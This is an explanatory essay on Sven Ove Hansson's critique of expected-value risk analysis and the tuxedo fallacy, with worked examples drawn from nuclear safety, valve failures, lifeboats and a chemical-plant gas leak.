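# Sven Ove Hansson's critique of expected utility in the ethics of risk, and the tuxedo fallacy

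## How risk came to mean expected value

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argued in *From the casino to the jungle* (2009) that people who advise on decisions often work as if they had reliable probabilities for every possible outcome, like gamblers at a roulette table. He called this mistake the tuxedo fallacy. In 2010 he added that philosophers had left questions about taking and imposing risks to decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. He argued that even perfectly known probabilities and harms do not settle what one person may morally do to another.

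These arguments are separate, but both concern expected value, which is calculated by multiplying how bad each outcome would be by its probability and adding up the results. Someone could agree that we seldom know the probabilities and still think we should decide by expected value whenever we do know them, or trust the probabilities completely and still object to having the danger imposed on them. In many technical fields, the word "risk" now means expected value, which is a fairly recent development.

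### Five meanings of one word

In ordinary speech "risk" is vague. Something bad may happen, and then again it may not. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, picks out five more definite uses, and smoking gives an example of each:

1. Lung cancer is one of the major risks for smokers. The risk is the unwanted event.
2. Smoking is the most important health risk in industrialized countries. The risk is the cause of the unwanted event.
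3. The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50%. The risk is a probability.
4. The total risk from smoking is higher than that from any other cause that risk analysts have studied. The risk is an expected value, here the number of victims that one should expect on average.
5. The probabilities of smoking-related diseases are so well known that choosing whether to smoke is a "decision under risk". The word now describes what the person choosing knows, and nothing about cigarettes.

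These senses are easy to confuse. If a smoker has a 10% chance of lung cancer, "the risk" can mean the cancer, the smoking or the 10%.

Engineers mostly use the third and fourth senses. A bridge-builder who talks about the risk of collapse almost certainly means its probability. But a probability always belongs to a particular event, as Hansson (2005) points out in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*. You can know exactly how probable a power failure is and still have no idea about the fires and electrical accidents that the same system might cause. Risk analysts wanted one number for all the danger in a system, and expected value, the fourth sense, gives them one.

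Hansson accepts all the meanings of "risk". In a conference talk, *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), he called attempts to abolish all but one of them "linguistic imperialism" and said that most such attempts favour defining risk as expected value.

### How the sum works

Suppose that some operation carries a 1% probability of an accident that would kill five people, and also a 2% probability of a different accident that would kill one. Multiply each number of deaths by its probability and add:

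0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 expected deaths.

The figure of 0.07 deaths is an average, so if the operation took place a hundred times with the same probabilities, one should expect about seven deaths in all. Hansson also gives the example of 200 deep-sea divers who each have a 0.1% risk of dying, which comes to 0.2 expected deaths for the group.

This measure is convenient because expected values can be added. An analyst can calculate the expected harm from each type of accident at a nuclear plant, total the results, and see how much each type contributes. Hansson quotes Cohen, a writer on nuclear risk, who noted in 1985 that the worst meltdown normally considered contributes only about two per cent of the average health effects of reactor accidents. Cohen's figures for that meltdown were 50,000 deaths and a probability of one in a hundred million per reactor per year, which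 multiply to 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor per year. Smaller or more probable accidents account for the other 98 per cent of the health effects.

The case for using expected value in policy is that it puts very different dangers on one scale, so an official with a limited budget can direct spending to where it prevents the most expected deaths. Also, when a great many people face small, independent risks, the actual number of deaths will probably be close to the expected number.

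### The Reactor Safety Study

Expected values go back to the 17th century, but the use of "risk" to mean expected value is more recent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), it entered risk analysis with the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a study of American nuclear power plants usually known as WASH-1400.

The study had an awkward predecessor. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for Congress, which was preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents, that an accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, as the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw the industry, based its estimate of the probability on little more than a poll of experts. It arrived at about one in a million per reactor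 per year, while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of this probability.

WASH-1400 was meant to supply proper probabilities. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about sixty people for three years at a cost of about four million dollars. They could not estimate the probabilities by counting accidents, because no commercial plant in the United States had yet had one that released significant amounts of radioactivity, so they broke the rare event into more common ones. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and traces what happens next depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from the failure of a whole system and works back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it, for which failure rates were available. The study gives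 the example of tossing a coin. Probably nobody has ever seen fifty heads in a row, but we know the chance of one head, so we can calculate that the chance of fifty is about one in 10^15. By combining many such steps, the team estimated the probability of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

This method is called probabilistic risk analysis, or probabilistic risk assessment. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission regards WASH-1400 as the first full-scope use of the method and says the method now plays a major role in the agency's regulation.

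To compare reactors with other dangers, the study also needed a common measure, and it adopted what it called a "technical definition of risk":

risk (consequences per unit of time) = frequency (events per unit of time) × magnitude (consequences per event).

For example, Americans had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and one in 300 was fatal, which gives a risk to society of about 50,000 deaths a year. Dividing by the population of 200 million gives the average person a risk of 0.00025 a year, or one in 4,000.

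By the same formula, an accident that happens every year and kills one person has the same risk as one that happens once in 10,000 years and kills 10,000, because both average one death a year. The study uses this example and adds that society generally reacts more strongly to the single large disaster.

WASH-1400 was careful in how it used the product of probability and consequence. Its main results include graphs of how probable accidents of each size are, so readers can see the rare disasters separately from the average. It reported early deaths, early illnesses, later health effects and property damage separately because there was no general agreement on what a human life is worth in money. It also left "a broader segment of society" to decide which risks are acceptable. The formula became more widely used than these precautions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that expected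 value is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, and that some risk analysts think it is the only correct one. Researchers on "risk perception" routinely ask people how serious various dangers seem to them, call the answers "subjective risk", and compare them with the expected value, which they call "objective risk".

### From expected deaths to expected utility

Decision theorists use a sum of the same shape, but they put something else into it. In place of deaths or money they multiply *utilities*, numbers that express how good or bad each outcome is. For an option L with possible outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on, which have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

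EU(L) = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + …

where u(O₁) is the utility of the first outcome. The theory tells you to prefer the option for which this sum is highest.

Utilities do not have to be proportional to anything countable, such as deaths. In the operation with 0.07 expected deaths, someone might think that losing five people in one accident is ten times as bad as losing one. If she assigns −10 to the first outcome and −1 to the second, her expected utility is 0.01 × (−10) + 0.02 × (−1) = −0.12. Someone who counts each death as −1 gets −0.07. The two agree about the probabilities and the number of deaths in each outcome but disagree about how bad the operation is. For the same reason, a person who maximizes expected utility can consider the disaster that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years worse than one death every year, even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

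In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic account of how to derive these numbers from a person's choices between gambles when the probabilities are known. The philosopher Stefánsson illustrates it with fruit in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Suppose you like apples best, then bananas, then citrus fruit, and you can choose either a banana for certain or a lottery that gives you an apple or a citrus fruit. If you are indifferent between the two when the chance of an apple is 75%, then the banana lies three quarters of the way up your scale from citrus to apple.

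Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this always works if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms. Stefánsson's version has four main ones. She can compare any two options (completeness). If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B (continuity). If two gambles share a part, that part makes no difference to which of them she prefers (independence). Anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses *as if* she were maximizing expected utility, whether or not she calculates it. Her utilities are fixed except for the zero point and the unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

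The reason to think expected utility is rational is that the formula follows from axioms that look like requirements of rationality. The best-known argument for the axioms themselves is the money pump. Suppose you would happily trade A for B and B for C, but strictly prefer A to C. Then you should be willing to pay a little money to trade C for A. You now have what you started with, minus the money, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

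But what if nobody can tell you the probabilities? A player at a European roulette wheel knows that the number 5 comes up with probability 1/37. Someone who bets on a football match has nothing comparable, since the result may depend on whether a hot-headed midfielder gets sent off. For cases like this the statistician Leonard Savage published another version of the theory in 1954. He began with preferences between acts, where an act leads to one outcome or another depending on the state of the world, and proved that if these preferences satisfy his axioms then they reveal utilities and also a single set of probabilities. The formula is the old one, with the person's own probabilities in it:

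U(f) = P(s₁) × u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂) × u(f(s₂)) + …

Here f is the act, s₁ and s₂ are possible states of the world, f(s₁) is the act's result in s₁, and P(s₁) is how strongly the person believes that s₁ is the actual state. The values of P are called subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief. The defence of the theory is much the same as before. Its central axiom, the sure-thing principle, is that a person choosing between two acts should ignore any state in which both have the same result, and there are arguments that a person who violates it does worse by her own standards than if she had complied.

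Mongin and Baccelli (2020) write in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* that most versions of the theory represent a person's choices as if she maximized the expected amount of some benefit specific to her. The expected number of deaths, by contrast, is the same for everyone who accepts the same probabilities, however they feel about large accidents.

In the 2004 paper, Hansson says that all the major variants of technological risk analysis rest on one model, which he calls "objectivist expected utility". The probabilities in this model are supposed to be frequencies or physical tendencies in the world rather than degrees of belief. The utilities are supposed to be proportional to some objective quantity, so that ten deaths are exactly ten times as bad as one. Expected deaths fit this description, but Savage's theory does not, because its probabilities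 are personal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory does not have to fit it either, because its utilities are personal. Economists often call this last theory "objective expected utility", but, as Stefánsson notes, "objective" then refers only to the probabilities. An argument that defeats the risk analyst's model may therefore not defeat the other two theories.

### Certainty, risk and uncertainty

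The fifth sense of "risk", which concerns what the chooser knows, comes from a distinction that economists trace to Frank Knight in 1921. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote the textbook definitions in 1957, and Hansson quotes them in the 2005 paper. A decision is made under *certainty* if each action is known to lead to one specific outcome. It is made under *risk* if each action leads to one of several possible outcomes and the decision-maker knows the probability of each. Their example is a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 for heads and costs $5 for tails, which has an expected value of $2.50. Certainty is the extreme case of risk in which every probability is 0 or 1. A decision is made under *uncertainty* if there are several possible outcomes whose probabilities are "completely unknown or are not even meaningful".

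Later writers broadened the last category. It now usually includes cases where the probabilities are partly known, as when a forecaster can say only that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4. Some writers keep the word "ignorance" for cases where there is no information about probabilities. The category has also come to include dangers that nobody has thought of, which Luce and Raiffa's definition excludes because it covers only a given set of possible outcomes.

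None of this matches everyday English. Most of us would call a tiger in the jungle a risk even if we had no idea how probable an attack was. In Luce and Raiffa's terms, an explorer who enters the jungle without knowing that probability is deciding under uncertainty. Someone who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain in the ordinary sense, but is at no risk of poisoning, because grass snakes are not poisonous.

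Luce and Raiffa used the word "known" loosely enough to include a decision-maker who "deems suitable to act as if" she knew the probabilities, and Stefánsson follows them. If a million similar patients have had an operation and it succeeded for 99% of them, a patient can reasonably treat her chance of success as 99%, even if no one could find out the true probability for her in particular. Savage's followers go much further. They hold that a rational person has degrees of belief about the football match too and can put them into the formula, so a decision under uncertainty calls for an expected utility calculation just as much as a decision at the roulette table does.

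## The tuxedo fallacy, 1996 to 2009

Hansson thinks that the roulette table is a bad model for most decisions about danger. *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996) develops this idea for cases in which people lack much more than the probabilities. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2004) summarizes the idea and applies it to nanotechnology. Under great uncertainty, we may not know what our options are, what they could lead to, whether to trust the experts, or even how to value the results. Critics of nanotechnology feared self-replicating machines that would replace the human race, and enthusiasts hoped for tiny devices that would clear blocked arteries. Nobody knew whether anyone could build either machine or what it would look like, so risk analysts could not estimate how often it would fail.

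In the 2005 paper, Hansson compares a gambler at a casino roulette table with an explorer who enters a part of the jungle where no human has been. The explorer knows that there are tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess how likely they are to attack. The jungle probably also contains undescribed species, from microorganisms to large animals, and some may be dangerous. The explorer does not know that these dangers exist, let alone how probable they are.

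In 2005 Hansson gave the name "tuxedo syndrome" to the habit of treating real-life decisions as if their odds were known, as they are in a casino. He renamed it the tuxedo fallacy in 2009. According to reatch's *The Tuxedo Fallacy*, the name comes from what people wear to a casino. Hansson worries that risk analysts and the people they advise will feel in control when they are not. The former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb describes a similar "ludic fallacy", which is mistaking tidy, game-like models for the real world.

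Hansson admits that almost no decision has strictly known probabilities, except for textbook cases with dice and coins that we assume to be fair. In his entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that treating a probability as known is a simplification, which is useful when engineers have a long and well-documented record of how often a component fails. It is much more dangerous when the figure is an expert's estimate for a new type of component. So the fallacy is a matter of degree, and you have to ask where an analyst's numbers came from before you can accuse her of it.

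### Why the probabilities are missing

The simplest way to find a probability is to count past cases. For example, you can estimate how often a car's airbag fails from records of crashes involving that car. Hansson points out that this does not work for a new model whose design has changed a lot, because there are no crash records for it yet. Nor does it work for very rare accidents, such as reactor meltdowns.

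The *Reactor Safety Study* got around this with event trees and fault trees. But an analyst can include only the chains of events she has thought of, and no method exists for finding every possible chain.

Even a familiar chain of events can be hard to put a number on. Suppose that an accident happens only if two safety valves both fail, and experience shows that a valve of this type has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both valves fail in that year is

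1/500 × 1/500 = 1/250,000.

(Hansson's text has 1/25,000, a misprint.) But the two valves may not fail independently. The same careless mechanic may service both, or a failure elsewhere in the plant may heat both beyond what they can withstand.

Hansson gives no figures for such a shared cause, but invented ones show how much it can matter. Say that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of some event that disables both valves. The chance of losing both is then roughly

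1/10,000 + 1/250,000 = 0.0001 + 0.000004 = 0.000104,

or about 1 in 9,600, which is 26 times the original answer. The records for single valves would hardly reveal this. If 1 in 500 is still each valve's total chance of failing, the shared cause accounts for only one in twenty of its failures. Yet it accounts for about 96% of the cases in which both valves fail.

The error of treating failures as independent grows with the number of valves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of three valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. If there were also a one in a million chance of a fire that destroys all three, the real figure would be about a thousand times higher. An analyst can add shared causes like this fire to the fault tree only if she has thought of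 them.

The risks of a technology also depend on how people behave when they use it. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) cites evidence that drivers whose cars had better brakes drove faster or braked later. Tests of the brakes alone would not have predicted this. The same machinery can be much more dangerous in one company than in another because their staff have different attitudes to safety.

People also make the estimates, and psychologists have found that we tend to be overconfident in our own. In the 2005 paper, Hansson imagines experts who study a new microorganism for medical use and put the chance of its mutating and becoming virulent at 1 in 100,000,000. The official who reads their report may be less concerned with whether a risk of that size is acceptable than with how far she can trust the number. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the experts' reasoning is badly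 wrong, and that if it is, the microbe has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming virulent. The possibility of a mistake then adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability of virulence, a thousand times the experts' figure. Hansson thinks that in some disputes where experts call the public irrational, the experts are discussing the estimated risk while the public is worried that the estimate is wrong.

### Dangers nobody has thought of

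Hansson thinks it can be rational to reject an action because it may have harmful effects that nobody has thought of. His example is a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better than the common earthworm and would eventually replace it. Researchers have investigated every specific worry and found that the new worm causes no extra erosion and is no more prone to disease. He thinks it would still be rational to refuse to release it.

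But someone could say the same about almost anything. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning scientists not to make polywater, a supposed new form of water, because it might grow at the expense of ordinary water and destroy all life on Earth. Polywater turned out not to exist. If everyone had heeded the warning, nobody would have tried to repeat the experiments, and we might still not know this.

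Hansson uses four criteria he proposed in 1996 to distinguish the earthworm case from the polywater case. One is asymmetry. Building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might conceivably lead to a nuclear war through some strange chain of events, but so might not building it, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. Releasing the earthworm, by contrast, is much more uncertain than not releasing it. Hansson thinks we can leave unknown dangers out of the decision when there is no such asymmetry, though an asymmetry alone is not enough to make them serious.

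Another criterion is novelty. People have built many bridges, but spraying a new substance into the stratosphere would be new. Physicists have sometimes feared that a more powerful particle accelerator would create a kind of matter that swallows the Earth. They decided the fear was groundless because particles with the same or higher energies already hit the Earth from space constantly.

It also matters whether the effects are limited in space and time. Global emissions and long-lasting pesticides are so serious partly because their effects have no such limits. The last criterion is interference with complex systems in balance, such as ecosystems and the atmosphere, because their balance may be impossible to restore after a major disturbance. Hansson adds that the same is arguably true of economies, which would be a reason to reform them gradually.

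Hansson claims only that these criteria can support intuitive judgement, but they sometimes guide decisions too. Someone who asks what is new about an accelerator can look into cosmic particles, and the answer may change her mind. In the nanotechnology paper, Hansson adds a test that works in a similar way. The objection that nanotechnology will widen the gap between those who have it and those who do not is a poor reason to single it out, because other new technologies, including those that would be funded instead, could be expected to do the same.

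The criteria are less helpful when they do not rule a danger out. Polywater seems to meet all four. Making it was more uncertain than not making it, the substance was new, the feared effect had no limits, and it would have upset every ecosystem on the planet. A good reply is that if ordinary water turned into polywater so easily, it would have happened in nature long ago. But judging that reply takes knowledge of chemistry, and applying the criteria at most reminds us to look for it.

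Hansson's criteria also give no way to weigh an unknown danger against a known benefit. If the new earthworm would greatly improve the harvests of poor farmers, the criteria can't be used to decide how much food the farmers should give up to avoid a harm that nobody can describe. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) has a similar list of warning signs, including irreversible harm and interconnected causes, but attaches a much stricter rule, to avoid systemic ruin "at all costs". Hansson's criteria are only for deciding which unknown dangers deserve serious attention.

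### Safety factors and barriers

Engineers used safety factors to protect people against unlisted dangers long before anyone calculated the probability of a reactor meltdown. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the greatest load that engineers expect on it. The German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended this factor for tension in the 1860s. According to the standard accounts that Hansson cites, the extra strength compensates for higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, mistakes in the theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error.

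In principle, engineers could use probabilities to deal with loads and materials, but they have too little data on the extreme cases that matter. For example, the gamma and lognormal distributions may fit a material's test results equally well but can give enormously different probabilities for extremely weak samples. The other three items are gaps or mistakes in the engineers' own understanding, and it is hard to see how anyone could correct a calculation for the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong.

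A bridge with a safety factor of 2 should stand up to one and a half times the expected load, whether the excess comes from overloaded lorries or from a mistake in adding up the weights. But engineers choose separate factors for separate kinds of failure, such as metal fatigue, and even together these may not prevent a failure that has nothing to do with strength.

Independent barriers also work without a list of the possible causes of failure. The Swedish nuclear waste plan that Hansson describes puts the waste in a copper canister, surrounded by clay, deep in rock. This is more than necessary by the usual standards of probabilistic risk analysis. But if the copper fails for a reason that nobody foresaw, the clay may still hold the waste. As with the two valves, the same cause could also destroy both barriers.

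Hansson's most striking example concerns lifeboats. The Titanic had enough for only about half the people on board, because its builders had divided the hull into watertight compartments and people believed it could not sink. Suppose a shipbuilder now designs a ship that really does seem unsinkable, and a probabilistic risk analysis gives an extremely low probability of sinking. At that probability, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they are expected to save, and the money could save more lives elsewhere. Hansson says a good engineer should still put in the lifeboats, because the calculations may be wrong and the result may then be a disaster.

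The strength of this argument depends on how wrong the calculations are likely to be. If the true probability of sinking is a thousand times the calculated one, as it was for the valves in the factory hall, the cost per life saved drops from $1,000 million to $1 million, and the lifeboats seem worth buying. If it is only twice as high, the cost is still $500 million, and leaving out the lifeboats could save more people. Hansson does not say how large an error the engineer should allow for, or how many barriers are enough.

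Hansson does not want engineers to give up probabilistic risk analysis. Drawing a fault tree is an efficient way to find the weak points of a complicated system, even if the total probability is unreliable. In the 2009 paper he called the method a useful tool that needs other methods beside it. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, say it is particularly good for setting priorities and for evaluating the effects of safety measures. An analyst can often compare two designs without knowing exactly how safe either one is. If she has overlooked a cause that adds equally to the danger of both, the comparison is still correct. But in most applications, according to Doorn and Hansson, there is too much uncertainty for the method to yield an objective probability of failure, and dangers without meaningful probabilities call for safety factors, so they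 call the two approaches complementary.

Some risk analysts have tried to account for unknown dangers in the probabilities themselves. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett work on safety margins for spacecraft, nuclear reactors and other systems whose designers may have to show that the probability of a major accident is below a set limit. Such a margin is rather like a safety factor applied to a probability. Vrouwenvelder (2014) goes further in *Reliability based structural design*, writing that a Bayesian analysis, in which probabilities are degrees of belief, should in principle be able to handle all the uncertainties about a structure. He adds that engineers also use other safety concepts in practice.

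### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can reply that nobody needs the true probabilities Hansson is looking for. The explorer already believes to some degree that a tiger will attack her, and she can decide on that basis.

Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, defends this view. Baron, a psychologist, describes two urns that each contain 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has red and black balls in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you correctly guess the colour of the ball that you draw. Most people prefer the urn with the known proportions, but Baron thinks that the difference is a matter of perception. Suppose you draw from the other urn and then toss a coin to decide whether your guess or the opposite colour wins. If a fraction r of the balls are red and you guess red, your chance of winning is

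½ × r + ½ × (1 − r) = ½,

whatever r is. You can also make the first urn feel mysterious by remembering that the ball will come from the top layer, and that you have no idea how many red balls are in that layer.

The same approach works for events that happen only once. If you would be equally happy to bet on a party winning the next election or on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70% are red, your degree of belief that the party will win is 0.7. Baron says that being unsure about the 0.7 usually makes no difference. Suppose you think the chance of some accident is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The expected utility is the same as if you were certain it was 2%, because the calculation uses only the average.

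Baron allows two exceptions. The first is when the judgment itself has consequences, for instance if the law forbids building any bridge with more than a 2% chance of collapse. The second is when you have good reason to think your judgment is biased. A man considering an affair would like to believe that his wife will never find out, so he should distrust his own estimate and stick to the rule against adultery.

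Otherwise he thinks you should use your best guess, because the rules people follow instead often amount to treating a probability as 0 or 1. This makes forecasts less accurate, as measured by the Brier score. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each stated probability and the truth (1 for what happened, 0 for what did not), so lower is better. Suppose it rains on 70% of days like today. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 and dry weather 0.3 will average 0.42, while one who always says rain is certain will average 0.6.

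This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that expected utility is useless unless we know the probabilities. The official with the microbe report could follow Baron's advice, since her allowance for the experts' mistakes was itself a degree of belief. But the reply does not defend the risk analysts whom Hansson is mainly criticizing, because their model requires probabilities that describe the world. If 1 in 100,000,000 only expresses how strongly some experts believe something, other people are free to disagree. Baron suggests a standard that everyone could share, the judgment of the best possible judge with all the available evidence. But to find out who judges well, you have to check many forecasts against what happened, and reactor meltdowns provide very little data for that.

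Hansson had already answered the Bayesians in 2004 by pointing to the limits of the human mind. An ideal Bayesian is never completely certain of any factual claim. She gives each one a probability and keeps the probabilities consistent. Hansson thinks nobody could live like this. Even a measurement relies on a good deal of theory, and we would never finish if we had to keep a probability for every part of it. We therefore treat many uncertain beliefs as true for the time being. An engineer designing a new product, for example, questions a few parts of it at a time and takes the rest for granted.

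Hansson imagines opening a revolver while looking for mislaid ammunition, checking it carefully and concluding that it is empty. He may say that he knows it is unloaded. But if somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no and explain this by talking about probability. He has gone back from certainty to uncertainty because the stakes have changed.

A Bayesian can explain the revolver example just as well. Suppose he thinks there is a one in a million chance that he overlooked a cartridge. That chance hardly matters when he puts the gun away in a drawer, but it matters a great deal when somebody wants to fire it at his head and he has nothing to gain. His degree of belief can stay the same in both cases, because the difference comes from the larger possible loss.

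The limits of our minds also do not show that expected utility is the wrong standard. Baron claims only that it makes sense to speak of a probability, not that we can always calculate one. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, conclude that safety factor rules are methods for making decisions, not criteria of what makes a decision right. A Bayesian could accept this, build bridges with a safety factor of 2, and still hold that the best bridge is the one with the highest expected utility. Hansson would say that a standard for unlimited minds has little relevance for us, and that we should ask how people can use their limited minds rationally. That is a fair question, but he does not answer it. He admits that there is no theory yet of when we should treat a belief as certain and when we should start doubting it again.

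Unknown dangers are harder for the Bayesian to handle. In Baron's examples, everyone knows the colours of the balls and the names of the parties beforehand. The explorer can believe to some degree that something she has not described will hurt her, and she could even bet on it. To calculate an expected utility, however, she also has to say how bad it would be. She can make up a number, and Baron would tell her that it is still her best guess. But she would probably do better to stop refining that guess and pack supplies useful in many different emergencies.

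## What decision theory leaves out of ethics, 1993 to 2010

Hansson thinks that even if we knew every probability exactly, calculating expected values would not tell us what we may do to one another. He was already moving toward this view in *The false promises of risk analysis* (1993), where he accused risk analysts of reducing political questions to technical calculations and neglecting many of the things that should influence which risks a society accepts.

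Hansson's later papers are about a division of labour between two branches of philosophy. Moral philosophers judge how good or bad definite outcomes are, and decision theorists combine those values with probabilities to work out which uncertain option is best. Eggleston (2017), in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of a doctor dealing with an outbreak of disease. A conventional antibiotic is certain to eradicate the disease partially. An experimental one has a 30% chance of eradicating it completely and a 70% chance of changing nothing. The doctor needs moral or medical judgment to assign utilities to complete eradication, partial eradication and no change, but she can then choose between the antibiotics by arithmetic alone.

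Hansson calls an option described only by its possible outcomes and their probabilities a probabilistic mixture. Most people who write about risk assume that the value of a mixture follows from the values of its outcomes. In 2004 Hansson wrote that this view is so conventional that people seldom state it, and that it is "grossly misleading". We have moral opinions about options with uncertain outcomes as well as those with guaranteed ones, and often more experience of the uncertain ones, since few of our choices have a guaranteed result. When these opinions conflict, Hansson sees no good reason always to favor those about guaranteed outcomes. He would adjust either set until the two fit together better.

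Hansson's simplest example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares throwing a brick at somebody from a high building with throwing a brick off the building without checking whether anybody is below. The first act is more likely to kill, but we can make the chances equal. Suppose the man who aims hits one time in ten, and the careless man throws his brick at an hour when somebody is in the way one time in ten. Both acts then carry a 10% chance of a death and a 90% chance of no harm. Most of us would still think that the man who aimed did something worse, because he was trying to kill.

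Hansson thinks it also matters who takes a risk and who has to live with it. Risking one's own life to make a fortune is different from risking a neighbour's. He thinks arguments about nuclear power have partly been a clash between supporters, who stress how small the risks are, and opponents, who object to the act of risking a calamity at all.

### The long run

One alternative to ranking mixtures by expected value is to judge each choice by what actually happens. Hansson imagines an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport, although the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. It holds, so by this standard she did the right thing, but hardly anyone would say so. The standard also could not have helped her decide, because she did not yet know the result. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart kept actual results as the test of whether an act is right but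 said that having the highest expected utility is enough to make an act rational. Frank Jackson went further in 1991 and made rightness depend on expected value.

The most common argument for minimizing expected deaths is that it saves the most lives in the long run. Suppose the expected number of traffic deaths in a region is 300 a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. If the deaths are independent, chance will typically shift each total by about 20, far too little to close a gap of 100. So making seat belts compulsory will almost certainly save lives.

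Hansson accepts this argument for seat belts but not for a single choice about a rare event. Suppose you must choose between a 0.001 chance of an accident that kills 50 people and a 0.1 chance of an accident that kills one. The expected numbers of deaths are

0.001 × 50 = 0.05 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1,

so you should choose the first if you want to minimize expected deaths. But you will make this choice only once, and chance has no opportunity to even out. You may save one life or lose 50. Hansson says that there is no compelling reason to go by the expected number if you look at such a case on its own.

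He then concedes that the choice may belong to a large group of decisions, and that it can be sensible to adopt one rule for the whole group. For instance, officials could minimize expected harm in all their decisions about safety equipment in cars. If you faced the choice above 10,000 times, always taking the 0.001 chance would lead to about 500 deaths, and always taking the 0.1 chance to about 1,000. A hundred times would be too few to be confident that the first policy would lead to fewer deaths. It would have about a 90% chance of killing nobody but nearly a 10% chance of killing at least 50 people, while the second would kill about ten.

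Hansson sees two limits to the argument that outcomes average out over many decisions. People can only consider so many decisions together, and how they group them affects the results. Workers may get more or less protection from radiation depending on whether officials group their exposure with other radiation problems or with other workplace problems. The more serious limit is that some catastrophes are too large for any group of decisions to offset. Even if everyone on Earth maximized expected utility from now on, a nuclear war would not average out, because there might be nobody left to make the later decisions. Hansson mentions that the Pentagon nevertheless assigned secret utilities to an accidental nuclear strike and to a failure to respond to an attack, and used them in designing its command systems.

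This is a good criticism of the long-run argument, but expected utility does not depend on that argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to a choice that you make only once. They also let you decide for yourself how bad 50 deaths are. Suppose you think that an accident that kills 50 is 150 times as bad as an accident that kills one. Then your expected utilities are

0.001 × (−150) = −0.15 and 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1,

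and you should choose the 0.1 chance of one death. The example therefore counts against minimizing expected deaths and not against maximizing expected utility. Hansson partly grants this. In the encyclopedia entry he says that expected utility rules out special caution about disasters provided that all deaths count equally and add up, "as most utilitarians are prone to do".

Such caution could lead you to accept many more deaths to avoid a disaster. If you rate each accident separately, 150 people dying one at a time is no worse on your scale than 50 dying together. According to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, some people see protection against costly over-cautiousness as an advantage of expected utility.

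### The gas leak

Hansson's best case is one in which the long-run argument works. Gas is leaking in the machine-room of a chemical factory, and only one person at hand can repair it. If the manager sends him in, he has a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the job. The alternative is to release the gas outdoors at once, which would be safe for him but would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.001 chance of dying. The expected numbers of deaths are

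0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.001 × 10,000 = 10,

so the manager minimizes expected deaths by sending in the repairman. This is also a fairly safe way to minimize the actual number of deaths, as Hansson says. He still thinks that a rational manager could refuse, because it would be unfair to the repairman and violate his rights.

Changing the utility of each number of deaths, as we did with the 50, does not resolve this case. If the neighbours' risks are independent, the chance that all 10,000 survive is only about 1 in 22,000, and around ten will probably die. If the repairman goes in, there is a 10% chance that nobody dies, and at worst one person does. So a manager who considers only the number of deaths, and thinks more are always worse, has to send him in, whatever utilities she uses. To defend releasing the gas, she has to say that it matters who dies, or how they came to be in danger.

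Hansson claims only that a rational person could let about ten people die to avoid being unfair to one, though many of us would find that unacceptable. His encyclopedia entry uses less lopsided numbers, a 0.9 chance of death for one person against a 0.01 chance for each of a hundred. The expected numbers of deaths are then 0.9 and 1, so the fairer choice adds only a tenth of a death on average. But this version is a weaker argument against expected utility. If the risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that all hundred people survive, compared with a 10% chance that the one person does, so a manager who mainly wants to avoid any death could choose to expose the hundred without thinking about fairness.

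The original case does show how much the numbers leave out. If the repairman hears the odds and volunteers, most of the unfairness disappears, but the expected numbers of deaths are still 0.9 and 10.

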